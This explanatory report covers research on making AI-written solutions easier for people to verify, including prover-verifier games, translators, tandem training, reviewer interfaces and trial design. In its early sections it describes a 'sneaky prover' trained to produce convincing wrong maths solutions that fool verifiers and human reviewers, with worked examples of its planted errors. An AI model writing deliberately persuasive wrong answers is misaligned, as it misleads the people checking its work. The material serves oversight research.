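The main study included no solutions from the sneaky prover. The evidence on those comes from an earlier pilot, in which 10 people had one minute to label each solution. They got a fairly high share right, but that share fell in later rounds, which suggests that the sneaky prover got better at fooling people.

The pilot's design makes this hard to confirm. Its reviewers saw the rounds in order over a month. If they grew tired or careless, their accuracy would have fallen even if the solutions had become no more deceptive. If they instead got better at spotting tricks, the solutions may have become even more deceptive than the results suggest. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the data, though the paper's abstract reports the decline without this warning.

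The solutions themselves give some independent support. In one from the first round, John takes three exams in three hours. The first takes 45 minutes and the second twice as long, so the third must take 45 minutes. The sneaky prover makes three errors, any of which a reader could catch: it adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33.

In a solution from round 3, Tom and Jerry split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet. The prover adds the areas correctly and explains why they must buy whole gallons, but it gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It rounds up to four gallons instead of three, so each person pays $100 instead of $75. The division is the only mistake, and few people would redo it with 45 seconds and no calculator.

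The sneaky prover trained against a verifier with a thousandth of its computing power, not against people, but some of what it learned apparently fools people too. The game depends on writing that is clear to small models also being clear to people, and deception may carry over in the same way. Since one model plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover, a developer who completes the training has a model that will write a convincing wrong solution when instructed to.

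Using one model for both the helpful and sneaky provers may also reduce the helpful prover's accuracy, which fell towards the end of each round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the shared weights could be the cause. Training two separate models might avoid this, and the developer could then keep the sneaky one private.

If the sneaky prover supplies flawed answers for critics and reviewers to check, a program can confirm that each final answer is wrong, so nobody has to invent or verify the flaw. Someone still has to locate the mistake before scoring whether a critic found it. The flaws also reflect what fools one small verifier, so they may differ from the mistakes models make unintentionally, as bugs planted by people do.

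### What it costs to fool the verifier

Kirchner and colleagues counted how many training steps a new prover needed to succeed in attacking the verifiers. For two of the three attacks, success meant that 95% of the new prover's answers were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as highly on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. For the third attack, which rewarded only a high score, success meant that fewer than 20% of the new prover's answers were right.

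By this measure, later and larger verifiers were generally harder to fool. But the counts show how much training an attack takes, which is different from soundness. An attack could fail because its average score was too low, even if some of its solutions fooled the verifier. An attacker could also succeed by training beyond the limit of 8,000 steps or using another method. Kirchner and colleagues say that a fuller evaluation would include standard attacks, some of which use access to the verifier's internal workings.

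They also tested the verifiers on the helpful prover's ordinary mistakes. For each problem, they collected up to 2,560 solutions, took equal numbers of right and wrong ones, and checked whether the one the verifier scored highest was right. Picking a correct solution gets harder as the set grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong solution with an unusually high score. Verifiers from later rounds picked a correct solution more often.

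### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%.

Whether the tax is worth paying depends on what happens after the model answers. Suppose a reviewer accepts every right answer, catches half of the less legible model's wrong answers, and catches 90% of the more legible model's. Out of 100 problems:

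| | Less legible, 80% accurate | More legible, 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 | 4 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 11% | 6% |

In this invented case, the legible model is better if a mistake would be very harmful, and the other model is better if unanswered problems matter more. If nobody checks the answers, the accuracy lost to legibility training has no benefit.

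Kirchner and colleagues suspect that they overestimated how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write answers that are easier to check (the "legibility tax"). Their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, and a model might do better if it could work out the answer in its own way before explaining it.

Some of the tension also appears among newer models not trained for legibility. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave a much smaller model the first part of each piece and tested whether it could reach the right answer from there. They averaged the results over different lengths of that first part, so reasoning scores well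 if it becomes useful early.

More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, gpt-oss-120B, ranked eleventh out of 12 for usefulness. But the third most accurate, Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked first, so a capable model can still write reasoning that a weaker one can use. Kimi's reasoning was long and repetitive, which might suit a small model better than a person with little time.

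Roytburg and colleagues also found some evidence that this score predicts whether a weak model can verify reasoning in mathematics and logic. The prediction was less reliable for reasoning that depends on facts. They used only problems that all the large models had solved, and no people took part.

### Rewriting a finished solution

Kim and Lee split the work between a solver and a translator to avoid this tax. They tested the models on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

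| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy could hardly differ from the solver's. The method removes the legibility tax by design if the rewritten solutions are easier to check, but Kim and Lee did not test that with people.

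The 22.3% figure also overstates how much accuracy the prover must lose in the original game. Kim and Lee used much smaller models than Kirchner and colleagues, a different training algorithm and only four rounds. Their prover also had to write its checkable solution without working out the answer first, which they concede could have been another main cause of its low accuracy.

The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator almost always passed its answer on. To discourage the translator from making wrong answers convincing, Kim and Lee reversed part of its reward during training. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and the researchers rescale the verifier's scores so that the average is 0. If all four versions keep the solver's answer, the rewards might look like this:

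| Rescaled verifier score | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| −0.8 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.0 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, the translator gets the highest reward for a version that is slightly more convincing than average. A version that looks doubtful gets −2, the same penalty as one that changes the answer. With four versions, no rescaled score can go much above 1.7, so even the most convincing translation of a wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than an unconvincing one. The reversal removes the incentive to be as persuasive as possible, but does not teach the translator to expose the solver's mistake.

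A good translation of a wrong solution would make the error easier to see, but a translator might only give the wrong answer a tidier explanation. Kim and Lee's published translations don't show which happens, because they all start from correct solutions. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers the solver's wrong solutions in original and translated form and comparing how many errors they catch.

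### Sharing the writing with a weaker model

*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different way to keep a strong model's writing understandable. During training, a weaker model takes over at random points and continues the solution. If the strong model writes something the weaker model can't follow, the weaker model will probably make a mistake, and the strong model will earn no reward.

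One example is a proof that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, started by a strong model and continued by a weaker partner. The strong model might start by defining a generating function, an advanced device that packs a whole sequence into one expression. This is valid, but many readers would be lost. The weaker partner could much more easily continue a proof by induction, which checks the formula for n = 1 and then shows that each case leads to the next.

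The training works as follows:

1. Both models receive the same problem.
2. After each word, a virtual coin toss decides which model writes the next one.
3. A program checks the final answer.
4. If the answer is right, training makes the strong model more likely to write such a solution. The weak model never changes.

After training, the strong model writes on its own. West and colleagues never had to define clear writing or tell the model how its partner differed from it.

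In the main experiment, both models were versions of Llama-2-7b. The stronger one had been trained on school mathematics problems and repeated each calculation inside double angle brackets, a format from its training data. It solved 39% of the test problems, compared with 24% for the weaker one, which did not use the brackets.

The strong model used the brackets in 99% of its answers before tandem training and in none after 20 updates. Its accuracy was 33% by then and later settled at around 30%. When it trained by the same method but wrote alone, it kept the brackets in 99% of answers, so writing with the partner removed them. Accuracy in the solo run still fell from 40% to 34%, which suggests that the simple training method caused much of the loss.

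In a small follow-up experiment, West and colleagues also penalised solutions that ended in a wrong answer and gave less weight to the words the weak model had written. Accuracy then stayed at about 40% as the stronger model adapted to its weaker partner, and the brackets still disappeared.

Counting the brackets is a convenient but poor test of how legible an answer is to people, because the brackets state each calculation explicitly, which might even help a reader check it. The same notation appears in the pink-frog solution that Kirchner and colleagues showed to reviewers. The study by West and colleagues involved no human readers.

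A weak model is a good stand-in for a person only if the same things are difficult for both. In experiments where the weak model worked in French, German, Serbian or Bulgarian, the strong model switched from English to that language within 80 updates. The method is meant to produce this kind of adaptation, but it would make the solutions useless to someone who reads only English.

Tandem training also has no sneaky role. It rewards solutions that a weaker model can continue, which resembles completeness, but it doesn't train any model to reject wrong solutions. A weak model might continue from a mistake without detecting it. West and colleagues warn that writing that is easier to continue could also be more persuasive where that is undesirable.

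### The same solution, presented differently

The human evidence for prover-verifier games comes from one set of school problems, which Kirchner and colleagues call relatively easy and standardised. The method requires known answers, so it is less suited to subjects where such answers are scarce. It also assumes that a conclusion can be justified in words. Most people can recognise a face, for example, but would struggle to write down reasons that someone else could check.

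Human studies from 2025 mostly changed how solutions were presented rather than how the model was trained. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students solutions to school mathematics problems, either as ordinary text or in one of three interactive formats. The interactive formats showed the same reasoning one step at a time with coloured highlights, as lines of simplified code, or as a diagram.

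| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Step by step | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Simplified code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90% on verdicts, higher than any group's average. The results for finding the faulty step are more informative, because a student could not find it just by rejecting every solution. These results suggest that layout can make a real difference. Students had no time limit, and the differences in time between pairs of formats were not statistically significant.

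Easier reading can also make people less critical. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight facts in the question and mark where the answer used them. The researchers showed 63 students answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with or without the highlights, and allowed two minutes for each. Highlights cut the average time from 62 seconds to 47. Students recognised 84.5% of right answers with highlights and 78.8% without, but they caught only 54.8% of wrong answers with highlights, compared with 72.2% without.

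Whether the highlights improve overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. They add 5.7 points on right answers and cost 17.4 points on wrong ones, so they help only if the share of right answers is above:

17.4 / (17.4 + 5.7) ≈ 75%

If 90% of answers are right, the highlights would raise reviewers' accuracy from about 78% to 81%. But out of 1,000 answers, reviewers would accept about 45 wrong ones instead of 28. Nguyen and colleagues note that highlights tend to make people believe an answer. A developer who tests legibility only with correct solutions, or measures only speed, would miss this effect.

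### Harder mathematics

No published human study appears to have tested solutions from a prover-verifier game on harder mathematics, code or long chains of reasoning. The closest evidence is about proofs and mostly measures how well people understand them. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) links each part of a written proof to a formal, computer-readable version. Readers of these proofs answered questions about them more accurately than readers of the ordinary version, and a mathematics instructor preferred the first group's descriptions of how the proofs worked. Understanding a proof should help people find errors in it, but the study's main results don't measure whether it did.

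Readers of research mathematics also need more than a quick verdict on a solution. According to *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), AI-written texts often fail to relate a result to earlier work or to give the overview a reader needs to decide whether the argument is worth their time. A solution might pass every line-by-line check and still have both faults.

A person who trusts a computer's check of a formal proof only has to read the statement of what it proves, to confirm that the statement means what it should. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured a set of computer-checkable proofs that OpenAI released in Lean. The proofs took up 21.6 million bytes, but the statements took up only 57,000, or 0.26% of the material.

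This check still requires a specialist. The files define many key concepts from scratch instead of using the standard library's definitions, so a reader has to check those new definitions too. According to OpenAI's own records, no human expert in the field had checked this part. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found no remaining confirmed substantive errors in the main results, but cautions that people had not independently reconstructed every informal proof.

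When people have to read the whole argument, checking it can take days. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) estimates that each of the 53 items in a collection of AI-written research would take three working days to review, or about 160 days in all. This is an assumption about work still to be done, since nobody has timed the reviews. The AI agents had already reviewed the research and corrected some major errors, and the people who checked part of it found no other major errors.

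## Testing whether review has become easier and more reliable

A firm considering either method can't predict its benefit from published averages. The firm's reviewers may know the subject better than the people in those experiments did, and its model may make different mistakes. A trial on the firm's own work would be more informative, but it has to measure errors as well as time.

### Setting up the trial

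The same basic procedure suits both methods:

1. Choose tasks with known correct results and answers like those reviewers normally see.
2. Collect real flaws, plant some others, and describe each one in writing.
3. Give every condition the same time limit, but let reviewers finish early.
4. Assign reviewers and answers to conditions at random.
5. Mix the order of the conditions.
6. Decide in advance what to measure and how many reviewers to use.

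Real flaws can come from past work, such as approved code that later needed a bug fix. Results for real and planted flaws should be reported separately, because planted flaws may not resemble the model's own. Reviewers should have about as much time as they would in normal work, since a very short limit exaggerates the value of anything that saves reading.

When every reviewer works both with and without help, differences in skill between groups can't skew the comparison. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 students read short Java programs. Each student read two programs of each of three lengths, one with an AI chatbot and one without. The researchers swapped the programs between students, so each appeared equally often with and without the chatbot, and randomised the order. If everyone had started without the chatbot, any benefit of practice would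 have looked like a benefit of AI. The prover-verifier pilot that showed its rounds in order had this weakness.

If the same people review answers both with and without a critic, those who have used the critic may start looking for the same faults when they work alone. Separate groups avoid this but require more people.

A rough calculation shows how many judgements a trial needs. Suppose unassisted reviewers catch 50% of flawed answers, and the firm wants to detect a rise to 60%. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% threshold, each condition needs about this many judgements of flawed answers:

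7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

The factor 7.84 comes from the significance threshold and the desired chance of detecting a real difference. The formula treats judgements as independent, so a trial in which each person judges many answers usually needs more judgements than the formula gives.

In their study of confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues used simulations for this calculation and estimated that 106 people answering 48 questions each would give them a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four correct answers per person. They also registered their hypotheses and analysis beforehand. In the first wave of 67 people, those with AI research guidance were significantly less accurate than those without it (72% against 74%), so stopping there would have led to the conclusion that the guidance did harm. The second wave showed no such difference, and neither did the main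 analysis of both waves together.

### What to compare assisted reviewers with

Assisted reviewers need at least three comparisons:

| Comparison | How to obtain it | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted reviewers | Similar people judge the same answers without help | People would have done as well anyway |
| The AI alone | Use the critic's or verifier's own verdict | The reviewer adds nothing to the AI's verdict |
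| Accepting every answer | Count the share of answers that are right | The score only reflects how often the answering model is right |

In an invented example, the answering model is right 75% of the time. Reviewers judge 78% of its answers correctly on their own and 83% with a critic's help. The critic's own verdicts are correct 86% of the time. The critic has helped the reviewers, but they are overruling it too often or in the wrong cases.

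Such results are common. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination typically beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. On their own, the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

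The AI should also be about as accurate in the trial as it is in real use. Some tests of debate, in which two models argue before a judge, compared it with a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Trusting that model gives only 50% accuracy, which is easy to beat. A harder comparison gives people the model's own best answer and its argument for it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten this comparison.

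Reviewers in a trial of checkability training also need to see answers from the same model without the training. If the two versions differ in accuracy, researchers should include equal shares of right and wrong answers from each and report the difference separately.

### Scoring the verdicts

Overall accuracy can conceal a large change in how people judge. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people who had the full article, three relevant paragraphs or an AI explanation. The published figures nevertheless imply very different rates of catching errors. If W is the share of answers that are wrong and r is the share of those that people reject, then:

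accuracy − acceptance rate = W × (2r − 1)

For people with the AI explanation, accuracy was 80.8%, the acceptance rate was 86.5% and W was about 30%, so r was about 40%. The same calculation for the other groups gives the middle two rows of this table:

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | About 91% | About 84% | About 98% |
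| Wrong answers rejected | About 74% | About 81% | About 40% |
| Average time for a correct verdict | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

People given the AI explanation missed more than half the errors but felt as confident as everyone else. A trial should therefore report reviewers' verdicts on good and bad answers separately, and compare their confidence with their accuracy.

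One way to do this is to ask reviewers for the probability that an answer is right. Recchia and colleagues asked for it three times: before people saw the AI's answer, after they saw it, and after they had done their research. They then converted p, the probability a person gave to the correct verdict, into log odds:

ln(p / (1 − p))

A reviewer who is 90% sure of the correct verdict scores 2.2, one who is undecided scores 0, and one who is 90% sure of the wrong verdict scores −2.2. Confident mistakes therefore lower the average more than hesitant ones. The researchers limited the probabilities to between 1% and 99% because complete certainty would give an infinite score.

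A trial of a critic model should also count the severe flaws reviewers find and the false alarms they accept. Experts have to grade the flaws and check the critic's comments beforehand, so that the count of false alarms doesn't depend on the reviewers' opinions. The people scoring the reviews shouldn't know which reviewers had help. The trial should still score the reviewers' verdicts, because McAleese and colleagues found that critiques didn't help people choose the working program.

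Reviewers should also say what is wrong with each answer they reject. Someone might correctly reject a program because of a bug that doesn't exist, and they can't count on being that lucky with the next program.

### Measuring how hard the work feels

The usual questionnaire for measuring how much effort people feel a task takes is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). *Connecting the Dots* (2026), a study of AI-generated links within documents, reproduces its six questions. They cover mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, success at the task, effort, and frustration, which includes feeling insecure or stressed. People answer each question on a numerical scale, and researchers often average the answers into a single workload score.

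The scale for the question about success runs from perfect to failure, so a low number means good performance. *Connecting the Dots* added a reminder of this for participants. Reporting the six answers separately is also useful, because a critic could reduce mental demand while making the work more frustrating.

Irons and colleagues used four of the questions, leaving out physical demand and time pressure. On a scale from 0 to 20, average workload was 11.6 with the full article, 9.7 with the three paragraphs and 9.5 with the AI explanation. Both short forms made the work feel easier by about the same amount, but only people with the explanation caught far fewer errors. A lower workload score is therefore an improvement only if people still catch as many errors.

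The questionnaire may also miss effort that people don't notice. White and colleagues attached a small vibrating motor to each student's shoulder or arm. It buzzed every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button each time. People generally respond more slowly when another task takes more of their attention.

Reaction times were 11.2% longer in the AI condition, and still 6.9% longer during the quiz that followed each program, when students no longer had the chatbot. The NASA-TLX scores, however, did not differ significantly. Average quiz scores were almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without.

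White and colleagues conclude that the students did not accurately perceive how much effort using AI took. That may be right, but the students filled in the questionnaire after the quiz, so their answers may partly reflect the quiz. With only 20 students, the study could also have been too small to detect a modest change in how hard the work felt. The students had to write questions for the chatbot and switch between screens, which they would not have to do with a critic's ready-made comments.

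*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed a much larger group, 2,590 people at a multinational software company. It also found that those who used AI for code review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the number of proposed changes. This is only a correlation, and people with the heaviest workloads may have been the most likely to turn to AI.

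The founding papers' main results don't cover how demanding reviewers found the work, and no published study appears to have used the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire, to test a trained critic or the solutions from a prover-verifier game. A firm that wants to claim that either method makes review feel easier will have to ask its own reviewers.

### A ready-made collection of flawed answers

Finding or planting flaws takes expert time, so existing collections are useful for a first trial. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, AI conference AAAI, 2026) provides five datasets of long answers. Experts have confirmed the correct answers and marked or described the errors in the others. One dataset covers law, surgery and Lojban, which this table lists separately. The last two columns give the share of flawed material for which the best model, or human experts, identified the right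 error.

| Material | Samples ready to use | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 222 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science | 382 | 69% | Not measured |
| Mathematics, science and finance problems | 190 | 87% | Not measured |
| Arguments about whether Python programs work | 1,266 | 77% | 60% |
| US contract and evidence law | 40 | 82% | 59% |
| Surgery | 212 | 82% | 85% |
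| Lojban | 120 | 87% | 87% |

The models included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since surpassed. The human scores are also less reliable than they appear. In medicine, the human score comes from a single clinician, whose description of the error had to match another clinician's, so the low score may partly reflect disagreement between doctors. A Claude model compared the descriptions, and it may have been biased towards certain ways of describing an error.

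The results show why a trial should score reasons as well as verdicts. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. In the hardest test, each argument gave the right verdict on a program but for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the fault in 40% of these arguments, and human experts did so in 26%.

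The longer version of *FindTheFlaws* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) explains how they made the flaws. GPT-4 drafted a wrong solution to each science question, and experts, most of them with doctorates, revised the drafts where they could. The solutions were meant to fool non-specialists, even those with internet access and a calculator. The medical errors are more natural because they come from GPT-4's own attempts at questions chosen to be hard for it.

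Establishing the right answers was difficult too. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer, so the researchers marked those questions as unreliable.

The researchers told the clinicians partway through that the model got only about 20% of these questions right. One clinician, who worked on every question, then agreed with the model 58% of the time, down from 69%. The other clinicians' agreement rates did not change noticeably. In a trial, reviewers in every condition should therefore receive the same information about how often the AI is wrong.

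To test a critic with the science dataset, a firm could give non-specialists a mixture of correct and flawed solutions, half of them with critiques. Reviewers would judge whether each solution is correct and mark the first wrong step, and the firm could compare their answers with the experts' annotation. The firm should first check that the critic was not trained on these public datasets.

For a prover-verifier game, researchers can use the datasets to test whether a verifier trained on mathematics also rejects flawed answers in medicine or law. Testing the prover takes more work because it can write new solutions to the same questions. Researchers can use the known answers to tell which solutions are right, but experts have to locate the errors in the new solutions.

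### When a faster review costs more

A trial's results may point in different directions, so the firm has to decide how much a missed flaw matters. Take an invented case in which an unassisted review lasts 10 minutes. With a critic it lasts 6 minutes, plus 1.5 minutes for every false comment the reviewer has to investigate. The critic saves time only if the average number of false comments per answer is below:

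(10 − 6) / 1.5 ≈ 2.7

Suppose the critic makes one false comment per answer, so that an assisted review takes 7.5 minutes. The firm reviews 1,000 answers, and 100 of them are flawed. Reviewers catch 70% of the flawed answers without help, but only 60% with the critic, because they search less for themselves.

| | Unassisted | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Total review time | 167 hours | 125 hours |
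| Flawed answers caught | 70 | 60 |
| Flawed answers let through | 30 | 40 |

With the critic, reviewers save about 42 hours but accept ten more flawed answers. The critic is worth using only if each extra missed flaw creates less than about four hours of work for the firm. A wrong figure in an internal draft might create less work than that, but a security hole could create far more.

The firm could spend the saved time on second reviews. In 42 hours, unassisted reviewers could recheck about 250 of the accepted answers. If the firm picked these at random and reviewers again caught 70% of the flaws, they would find about seven more. That would leave 33 flawed answers, still slightly more than without the critic.

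Wrongly rejecting good answers also takes time. If false comments lead reviewers to reject 5% of the 900 good answers instead of 2%, there are 27 more rejections to deal with. At half an hour each, they take 13.5 hours, about a third of the time saved.

### Choosing a method

A critic is easier to try first because a firm can add one to existing answers. It works better when a reviewer can confirm the flaw, such as a faulty calculation, than when the main weakness is a matter of judgement, such as a research plan that isn't worth carrying out.

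If a trial of a critic gives disappointing results, the firm should look at the flaws that reviewers missed and count how many the critic had reported. If the critic reported most of them, reviewers may need clearer critiques, more time or more expertise. If it missed most of them, the firm needs a better critic.

A developer can train a model to give answers that are easier to check only if it controls that model and has plenty of problems with known answers. The developer should test the results on the kind of work its users do, not just on school mathematics.

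Both methods need further checks after adoption because reviewers' habits and the models change. McAleese and colleagues noted that few long-term studies had followed reviewers' productivity and the quality of the models trained on their work. A firm can keep testing its review process by occasionally adding answers with known flaws to the normal queue, as long as it removes them before anyone uses them.

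A developer could also combine the methods by training a model to write checkable answers and giving reviewers a critic. No published study appears to have tested this combination with people. A trial would need to test both ordinary and checkable answers, each with and without critiques. If reviewers caught 50% of flaws in ordinary answers alone, 60% with either method and 62% with both, the second method would add little, probably because both help reviewers catch the same flaws. The critic might also do worse on checkable answers if it had trained only on ordinary ones.
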